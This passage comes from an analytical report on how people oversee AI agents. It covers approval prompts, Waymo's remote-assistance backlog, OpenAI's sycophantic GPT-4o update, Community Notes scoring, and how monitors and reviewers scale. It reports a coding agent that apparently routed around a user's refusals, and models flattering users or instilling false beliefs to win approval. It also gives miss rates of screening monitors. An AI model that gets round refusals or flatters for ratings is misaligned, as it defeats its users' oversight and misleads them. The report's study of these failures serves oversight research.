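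Developers took more care when the stakes were higher. One who was working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on the developer's knowledge of it in meetings. Another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". This supports the view that people shift their oversight to where it matters. But the participants were all experienced programmers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where Dhanorkar and Passi worked, and the interviews took place a year before auto mode became the default.

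*Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of permission decisions mentioned earlier, combined 18 interviews from the summer of 2026 with a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. 70.1% also said they paid close attention to permissions, so some people evidently count skimming as close attention.

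The survey gives some support to both accounts of the effect of experience. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent as it works. Yet 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 40.2% said they sometimes let the agent run with little monitoring. *Let the Agent Do It?* treats the 33.6% as a probable underestimate, since people are reporting on their own carelessness. Deadlines can also make people less careful. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they wouldn't read anything, just test the result and ship it.

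Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found a harmless alternative, as designers of coding agents often intend, but the user couldn't tell. A record of approvals would show those refusals as successful oversight. But if Ana refuses a subscription at one shop and her assistant takes out a similar one at another, her refusal has achieved nothing. The study suggests letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

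### Whether overseeing an agent erodes skill

Ana knows roughly what a water filter should cost because she used to buy them herself. After three years of letting the assistant buy them, she may not know whether $29 is a good price. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that using an agent weakens the abilities a person needs to supervise it.

"Ironies of automation", a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, is cited for the argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared when intervention matters most. A machine that handles all the routine cases leaves people with only the rare and difficult ones, without the practice that would have prepared them.

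The operator may lose track of what the system is currently doing, or lose the ability to judge whether the system is doing it well. A programmer who has lost track can catch up by reading the recent changes for an hour. Regaining the ability to judge the work could take months of practice, and the programmer may not notice having lost it.

Skill probably matters. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming ability helped people find hidden defects, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. The evidence that using agents destroys skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into earlier automation, developers' own accounts, and studies of chatbot users, one of which found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi spent a long time making a change as small as a font size because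 he or she hadn't written the code. That shows unfamiliarity with one program, not a lasting loss of ability. A stronger test would follow the same reviewers for several years and regularly measure how many planted errors they caught without help.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that users of an agent have to authorise actions, often partway through a long plan, rather than judge the pages a search engine returns. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Experienced users of Claude Code have clearly adapted in some way, but Mitchell and colleagues fear that people will adapt by reading less.

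Others say that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are such tools. But they caution that people need judgement to use an explanation, and the problem is that their judgement declines. An explanation can also be wrong, or people can trust it more than they should. The checklist experiment described earlier supports this to some extent, since it left people more confident in the errors they missed.

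The most radical objection to human oversight is that well-aligned systems will make it unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while safety rules require oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' approval can produce such systems, because tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim. This reply is strongest for serious and irreversible actions. For small ones, the off-switch calculations suggest that a fairly reliable agent can do better without a fallible reviewer, even if it is imperfectly aligned.

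Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers preserve their skill by regularly doing the underlying work without AI, taking enforced breaks and rotating between tasks. If each reviewer worked unaided for half a day a week, the team would lose a tenth of its reviewing time. An employer can accept that loss and require the practice, but nobody can require ordinary users like Ana to do their own shopping, so any decline in their skill is much harder to prevent.

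### Waymo's cars and the power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis send questions to trained staff instead of to their passengers. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), "fleet response" agents answer these questions when a car encounters particular situations. TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* reports that the agents see live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional map of what its sensors detect. This gives them more information than Ana had in her short prompt.

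Some of the questions are close to requests for approval. When a traffic signal has no power, a Waymo car treats the junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests a "confirmation check" before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new and that they worked during smaller power cuts.

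On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a much larger power outage hit San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The article also describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. According to the company, so many cars requested confirmation at around the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo suspended the service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

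On an ordinary day, self-driving cars might ask for approval at different times and for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a badly parked lorry. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at once, so an operator that hires enough reviewers for the average day can then have far too few. The same could happen with a shopping assistant if a large shop changed its checkout page and a million users' purchases needed approval.

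Waiting was also harmful here because a car stopped at a junction blocks everyone behind it, whereas a delayed payment usually affects only the person who ordered it. Stanford CIS noted that some of the cars were blocking other Waymo cars. A blocked car cannot move even if staff correctly tell it to go ahead, so clearing a jam may mean moving certain cars first, which is difficult if staff handle each car as a separate case. Suspending the service dealt with the whole fleet, which answers to individual cars could not have done.

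An emergency can increase the number of approval requests while weakening the channel that carries them. TechYes pointed out that sending video to remote staff requires bandwidth, which may be scarce during a power outage. Waymo didn't mention this as a cause of the delays in its account.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This is compatible with Waymo's explanation that the cars could cross a junction with dead signals, but a rule about asking for human approval, which the company had written for a smaller fleet, caused the trouble.

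Waymo's account doesn't give the ratio of staff to cars, and TechYes's reporter looked for a figure but couldn't find one. In November, a month before the power cut, Waymo announced that its remote assistance programme had passed an audit against the industry's best practices by TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company. Passing the audit evidently didn't ensure that the programme could keep up in a citywide emergency.

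Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also plans to improve its emergency procedures and train more first responders. The immediate steps it lists don't include adding remote staff. Like Anthropic, Waymo dealt with an overloaded approval channel mainly by leaving more decisions to software.

Whether removing the checks was wise depends on how often staff had told a car not to proceed. If they had overruled it once in 10,000 requests, the checks added delay and very little safety, but if they had overruled it once in 50, removing the checks could cause crashes. Waymo didn't publish this figure with its account.

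### What company records leave out

A company can count approvals automatically, but someone has to judge which ones were mistaken. An audit could estimate how many were. Suppose users answer 100,000 prompts and approve 97% of them. Independent experts check a random 2,000 of the 97,000 approved actions and find ten that were harmful, which suggests about 485 in all. They also check the 3,000 refused actions and find that 600 were harmful. Users therefore approved about 485 of an estimated 1,085 harmful actions, a miss rate of about 45%. If the experts had found only one harmful action in their sample of approvals, the estimated miss rate would be about 7%, though the approval rate would still be 97%.

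The experts would need access to the AI's actions and enough context to tell what each user wanted, which creates privacy and cost problems. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. People who refuse, such as bank employees, may do different work from people who agree.

Companies also choose what to publish and when. Anthropic released its most favourable comparison of people and software in the announcement that made its software the default. Waymo described its backlog without saying how long the cars waited. Even if the published figures are accurate, an outsider can't tell whether unpublished ones would lead to a different conclusion.

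For Waymo, useful records would include the time of each request and answer, the number of staff on duty, and how often the staff's answer differed from the car's own choice. A regulator could demand these records after any serious delay. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the power cut showed a need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote help.

People in San Francisco could at least see that something had gone wrong, because the cars were stopped in the road. When a coding agent deletes the wrong files, or an assistant signs Ana up for a subscription, it happens on a private computer or phone. The only trace may be a log entry marked "approved" unless the user notices and complains.

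## Ratings and reports from large numbers of users

Ana could write to the company about her unwanted filter subscription, or she could just tap a thumbs-down. Refusing a purchase in the approval channel stops that purchase. A rating usually comes too late to stop anything, but the operator can combine it with a million others and change how the assistant treats everyone.

The combined figure describes only the people who respond. Suppose 10% of users dislike a new feature and are five times as likely to rate it as those who like it. About 36% of the ratings will be negative. If the annoyed users leave without rating, all the ratings could be positive. In two well-documented cases, OpenAI used ratings to train ChatGPT, and the social network X uses them to decide which corrections to display.

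### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

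Including user ratings in the total score can also encourage flattery. For example, someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the other signals and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w in the total and the other signals have weight 1 − w, the candid answer scores 0.9 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.7 + 0.2w. The flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.4, even though nobody decided that the model should flatter.

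OpenAI didn't publish the actual weights of its reward signals. It believes the update weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

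Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, so this one had the same weakness as the training, which is that people who enjoy flattery will reward it.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, although its staff had discussed the risk. The company chose the favourable numbers over its testers' impressions and released the update, which the testers had no power to delay. It later said this was the wrong call.

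The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

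OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is expert judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release and to let volunteers try some versions early.

In its first account, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would address the cause more directly, but it is hard to do. Someone who quits their job with ChatGPT's encouragement might give a thumbs-up that day and regret it a year later, when OpenAI may already have replaced the model.

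### Harms that users rate well

Users of other chatbots also like flattery. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted those models more.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search for more serious effects in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for cases where Claude could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with its own, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, some users asked Claude to write their messages to a romantic partner and apparently sent them word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

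The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This doesn't prove that users liked the harmful part, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

Most of these conversations showed only a potential for harm. In a smaller number, the user's words suggested that harm had occurred, and the ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted against their values or given up their judgement gave far fewer, and many expressed regret. People seem to rate a conversation lower when they realise it has harmed them, and those who have adopted a false belief don't realise it.

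Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use during training to reward an AI for answers it predicts people will prefer. They had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite these harms didn't make harmful answers much more or less common. The extra criteria may have offset some of the effect of users' ratings, but they didn't reliably steer the AI away from harm.

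### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, volunteers write short notes to add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X uses these ratings to decide whether to show the note to everyone. The system, Community Notes, began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch.

A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who worked at Twitter, as X was then called, describe a scoring model that avoids this. It predicts each rating as

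μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the general level of ratings across the system.
- i_u is the leniency of the rater, since some people mark almost everything helpful.
- i_n is the quality of the note.
- f_u × f_n is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It raises the predicted rating when they are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

The software finds the values that best fit all the past ratings, without using any data on people's politics. People who tend to like the same notes therefore get similar viewpoint values. The software uses only i_n to decide whether to show the note.

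Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the general level is 0.3, and all raters are equally lenient. Note A mocks a politician whom the larger group dislikes, and Note B links to official figures.

| | Larger group rating it helpful | Smaller group rating it helpful | All raters | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
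| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 |

The model attributes the gap between the two groups to viewpoint. It calculates a note's quality as the midpoint between the groups' averages minus the general level, which gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20 for note A and 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 for note B. In 2022, a note needed at least 0.40 to appear, so only note B would have qualified, even though note A would win a vote.

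The software also pulls each note's quality score towards zero, to avoid relying on a handful of ratings. In the simplified version in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026), this has the same effect as adding a fixed number of extra ratings that favour neither showing nor rejecting the note. With five extra ratings, note B would score 0.43 if it had 100 real ratings but only 0.30 if it had ten, which is too low for X to show it.

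Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by an older rule, which required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", the figure was 22%.

### AI writers and human raters

Volunteers can't write a Community Note for every misleading post on X. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes too, with only people rating them. X accepted its first AI writer in September 2025.

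Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system, describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. An AI writer must first pass automatic quality checks on 50 notes. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows about 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. If raters reject at least eight of the last ten notes on which they reached a verdict, the limit automatically falls to two a day, which is close to a stopping rule.

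Two studies compared the share of notes that X showed:

| | Period | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI writer, and human notes on the same posts | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes across the platform | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The first row comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, by Li and Bakker (2026), who built the AI writer. Raters preferred its notes to human ones, and among politically moderate raters its average rating was about ten percentage points higher. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human note usually came first and collected more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for the AI notes. The scoring penalises notes with few ratings, so X showed fewer of the AI notes even though raters preferred them. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated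 every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

The second row comes from *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). The two rows are compatible because the second covers all AI writers and compares notes on different posts. AI writers may also have become faster. By June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, X's own AI writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer had both proposed notes. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings. It uses few ratings partly because it deletes notes whose early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three.

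X trained one of the models behind this writer on what raters had found helpful. That resembles OpenAI's use of thumbs data and carries a similar risk, since the model might learn to sound neutral and well sourced instead of being right. There are two safeguards. A note must appeal to people who usually disagree, so flattering one side isn't enough, and new raters judge every note before the public sees it. Neither would stop an error that both sides believe. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but the study was published in 2024, before X allowed AI to write notes.

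In a third arrangement, an AI drafts a note and volunteers suggest improvements. De and colleagues found that later versions scored better than first drafts, yet X showed only 1.8% of these notes. A shortage of ratings seems to be a major cause. The notes had a median of five raters, compared with 23 for human notes, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Each revision needs new ratings because those of the old version don't carry over. Ratings of an assistant that changes every few weeks would have the same problem.

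### Slow verdicts

A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it. In June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten, according to Miller and colleagues. Many were on posts that few people saw.

Ratings take time to arrive, and so do requests for notes. Half the posts in the AI writers' most selective feed, which contains the posts with the most requests, were over ten hours old when they entered it. In the largest feed, the median age was about three hours, but X opens that feed only to writers with a good record. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that criticism of slow notes led X to test a new scoring method in November 2025.

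Delay matters because a note can't undo earlier reposts. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. If a post would get 10,000 reposts without a note, and 6,000 come before the note appears, the note prevents about 1,840 of the remaining 4,000, or 18% of the total.

### Organised raters

People can also campaign against a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes how an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that lacked credible evidence. A note refuting it reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but reporters found at least twenty other appeals by this channel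 and another.

Requiring agreement between opposing groups makes it harder to get a bad note published, but may make it easier to remove a good one, because a campaign only has to prevent the groups from agreeing. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of genuinely helpful notes.

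New accounts are another weakness. According to Goyal and colleagues, the model treats newcomers as politically neutral until it has enough of their ratings to estimate their viewpoint, and neutral raters have the most influence on a note's estimated quality. They propose giving more weight to people whose past ratings, adjusted for viewpoint, matched the quality the model estimated from everyone's ratings. In tests on notes with many ratings, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to be equally accurate and resisted simulated attacks better. But it might give less weight to an honest person who notices a problem before others do.

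### Rating before or after release

The two systems differ in more than their formulas:

| | Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Any user who chooses to | Volunteers who have joined the programme |
| What they rate | An answer to their own question | A note meant for everyone |
| When they rate | After receiving the answer | Before X shows the note widely, and afterwards |
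| Main way to game the ratings | The model learns to please its raters | Groups of raters act together |

Whether users rate content before or after others see it matters most when ratings are scarce. X doesn't show a Community Note that nobody has rated, so the misleading post stays uncorrected, while ChatGPT's answers reach people whether or not anyone rates them.

Before letting a shopping assistant recommend a new kind of subscription to a million users, a company could ask a few hundred volunteers to rate the offer, including both bargain hunters and people who mainly want to save time. This works for things that many users will see in the same form. It wouldn't help with an unusual request from a single user, because collecting enough ratings would take longer than the user would wait.

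### Faults that ratings find and miss

Ratings and reports work well for finding faults that are common and easy to see. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI needed only two days of monitoring, including user feedback, to recognise a problem its tests had missed.

Rare faults barely change an average. Suppose that 90% of the assistant's ratings are positive, and that one buyer in 2,000 gets an unwanted subscription and always gives a thumbs-down. The positive share falls to about 89.95%, and an A/B test would need several million ratings of each version to detect the change reliably. Written complaints are better at revealing such faults, as they were for the committee. At 70 cases a day, about 100 complaints would arrive each month even if only one affected user in 20 wrote in.

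But Ana would probably have given her purchase a thumbs-up at the time. The operator could ask her again after the second filter arrives. Asking again helps with harms that people eventually discover, if the operator waits long enough.

Asking users again later is less useful when they welcome the harm. Sharma and colleagues found cases where people had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated. Most of these people still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Some had ended relationships or lost money. Such users might well give another thumbs-up in a second survey, so someone else has to read the conversation.

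## How many decisions people can review

Reading a conversation or checking a purchase takes time, so the number of reviewers a company can hire limits how much of an assistant's work people other than its users can check.

### Reviewing every action

The shopping assistant takes 20 actions a day for each of a million users, or 20 million in all. If a trained reviewer needs 30 seconds per action and reviews for six hours a day, they can judge 720 actions a day. The company would then need about 28,000 reviewers working each day, or one for every 36 users. If each reviewer works five days a week, it would need to employ about 39,000. At an assumed cost of $40,000 a year per reviewer, that would add almost $1,600 a year to the cost of serving each user.

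The number of reviewers needed is proportional to the time spent on each action, and 30 seconds is only a guess. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action and let through 40% of the overreach. At that speed, about 7,300 reviewers working every day would be enough. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people took about four minutes to find an error in an agent's finished answer, which would require over 220,000 reviewers.

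### Why answers slow down before reviewers are fully busy

A company needs more reviewers than the average workload would require, because requests arrive irregularly. A reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at eleven.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random moments, and review times that vary widely around an average. If λ requests arrive per hour on average, and the reviewer can answer μ per hour, the average time from request to answer, in hours, is

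W = 1/(μ − λ).

At 30 seconds per request, the reviewer can answer 120 an hour. The formula then gives:

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Average number of unanswered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 | 2.5 minutes | 4 |
| 95% | 114 | 10 minutes | 19 |
| 99% | 118.8 | 50 minutes | 99 |

Raising the share of time reviewers are busy from 95% to 99% adds fewer than five requests an hour but makes users wait five times as long. At 100%, the queue keeps growing. Idle time keeps the wait short, so a manager who cuts staff because reviewers are idle for a fifth of the day will make users wait longer.

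Larger teams can safely work closer to their limit. If ten reviewers share one queue and are each busy 95% of the time, the average time to an answer is about 80 seconds instead of 10 minutes, because one difficult case no longer holds up every request behind it. This assumes that requests arrive independently. When one event prompts many requests at once, as the power cut did for Waymo's cars, even a large team can fall behind.

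### Checking a random sample

A company could instead check a small random sample of actions after the AI has taken them. The AI then doesn't have to wait for approval, but finding rare faults still takes many reviews. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of actions, the chance of seeing none in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company needs n ≈ 3/p reviews.

To be likely to catch a fault that occurs once in 100,000 actions, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 actions. This would take ten reviewers 42 days, during which the fault would happen more than 8,000 times. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the faults they see, they would need to check 500,000 actions.

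Choosing which actions to sample makes a huge difference. In the earlier example, each user buys one thing a week, and one purchase in 2,000 brings an unwanted subscription. To have a 95% chance of including one such case, the company needs:

- about 840,000 reviews if it samples from all actions
- about 6,000 if it samples only purchases
- about 120 if it samples only purchases that start a subscription, assuming that one purchase in 50 does.

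The last of these takes one reviewer an hour. But someone must first suspect that subscriptions are a problem, and the log must contain enough information for a reviewer to tell that Ana didn't want one. A company could split its reviewers' time between suspicious categories and a random sample of everything else. The random sample might reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

### Screening actions first

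Neither method stops a harmful action in time at a price the company could pay. A screening model might make this possible by sending people only the actions that look risky. We assume that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that the model performs as well as the one Anthropic tested on its coding agent, which missed 17% of overreaching actions and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. A shopping assistant's screening model could do better or worse.

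Of the 2,000 harmful actions a day, the model flags 1,660 and misses 340. It also flags about 80,000 harmless actions. People then have almost 82,000 actions to review, which takes about 113 reviewers instead of 28,000. But only one flagged action in 49 is harmful. If reviewers approve 40% of the harmful ones, as Yan's participants did when they judged every action, another 664 harmful actions go through. In total, about 1,000 of the 2,000 harmful actions go through.

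In general, if the screening model misses a share m of harmful actions, and people approve a share a of the ones it flags, the share that passes is m + (1 − m)a. Changing one assumption at a time, except where the table names two, gives:

| Assumption changed | Reviewers needed | Flagged actions that are harmful | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | 1 in 49 | 50% |
| Each review takes 60 seconds | 227 | 1 in 49 | 50% |
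| One action in 1,000 is harmful | 134 | 1 in 6 | 50% |
| The model flags 0.2% of harmless actions | 58 | 1 in 25 | 50% |
| The model misses 7% of harmful actions | 114 | 1 in 44 | 44% |
| The model misses 6.6% and flags 8.5% of harmless actions | about 2,360 | 1 in 911 | 44% |
| People approve 20% of flagged harmful actions | 113 | 1 in 49 | 34% |
| People approve 86% of flagged harmful actions | 113 | 1 in 49 | 89% |

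The 7% comes from artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used to test auto mode. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the screening model, and warns that the rate on real work may differ. The row with 6.6% and 8.5% covers the model's quick first pass alone. Using only that pass requires about 20 times as many reviewers, but reduces the share of harmful actions that get through only from 50% to 44%.

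The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on false alarms and the time each review takes. The share of harmful actions that pass depends mostly on how well reviewers judge what they see. The last row assumes they block only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did. At that rate, reducing the model's miss rate from 17% to 7% would only lower the share of harmful actions that pass from 89% to 87%.

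Even the 40% approval rate may be optimistic for full-time staff. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request reaches the fiftieth after 25 minutes, and Anthropic's testers blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands beyond that point. Breaks and rotation to other work would raise the number of reviewers needed above 113.

The company could also block everything the model flags and employ no reviewers. Only 17% of harmful actions would pass, but the assistant would wrongly refuse each user about once every 12 days. In this example, reviewers approve up to 80,000 harmless actions a day and let through 664 harmful ones. Leaving aside their wages, the reviewers are worth having unless a harmful action does more than about 120 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. That favours human review for small purchases and automatic blocking for actions such as transferring someone's savings.

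The 113 reviewers would also have no idle time, so they could never catch up after a delay. If flagged actions arrive evenly around the clock, at about 3,400 an hour, a team with 30 reviewers on duty at a time (120 in total) can answer 3,600 an hour and keep the average wait under a minute. But if a change to a large shop's checkout page doubles the number of flagged actions for two hours, the team then needs about 32 hours to clear the backlog. With 36 reviewers on duty (144 in total), it needs about five and a half hours.

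### A company whose output outgrew its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortage at a software company. The study tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before the developer merges it.

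The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The company now had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had before. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number without human review rose from 11 to about 99. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, although the number with one rose from 39 to about 65. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved the extra ones without comment. So the company's capacity for careful review grew roughly in line with its staff. AI reviewers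 covered the rest, and the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

Despite the drop in human review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Much of the lost human review may have been unnecessary, at least once AI reviewers were available. People may also have shifted their attention to the changes that needed it most.

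But the figures don't show that the company could safely do without human review. Developers undo a change only if someone notices a fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The data can't show whether the extra fixes were repairs to old code or to new AI-written code. However, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature, which is mild evidence against a wave of new bugs.

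The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit developers' use of the tools. Developers chose when to start using them. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, AI accounts for an increase of only 46%, though their other methods gave both higher and lower figures. The shortage of reviewers would matter whatever caused the growth. But faulty code is often easier to undo than a payment, so a company that accepts less human review of code has less reason to do the same for purchases.

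Other studies give a mixed picture of whether people review AI-written code less:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of pull request. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written ones, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor.
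- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone except their author.
- In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones, though developers merged them faster.

The last two findings may be compatible, since a few long discussions can raise the average even when most pull requests get no comments. Together, the studies suggest that review is often cursory, but not that AI is always the reason.

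### AI reviewers that share mistakes

If people can't keep up, an operator could add a second screening model to catch what the first one misses. If each model misses 17% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 2.9% get past both, which would cut the number missed from 340 a day to 58.

However, AI models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

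If two models each miss a share m of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, they both miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m) of them. With m = 17% and ρ = 0.56, that is about 11%, or 216 harmful actions a day. The second model still helps, but much less than it would if its mistakes were independent. This calculation assumes models share as many errors when screening actions as when comparing answers, which may not be true.

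Adding more models of the same kind has little effect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same abilities would be right about 94% of the time. The panel carried about as much information as two independent votes, and Kohli estimates that an unlimited number of similar models would carry only as much as 2.6 independent votes.

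Agreement between the models was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. But Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most of 100 people chose, and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. Screening has a similar difficulty when it's unclear what the user authorised.

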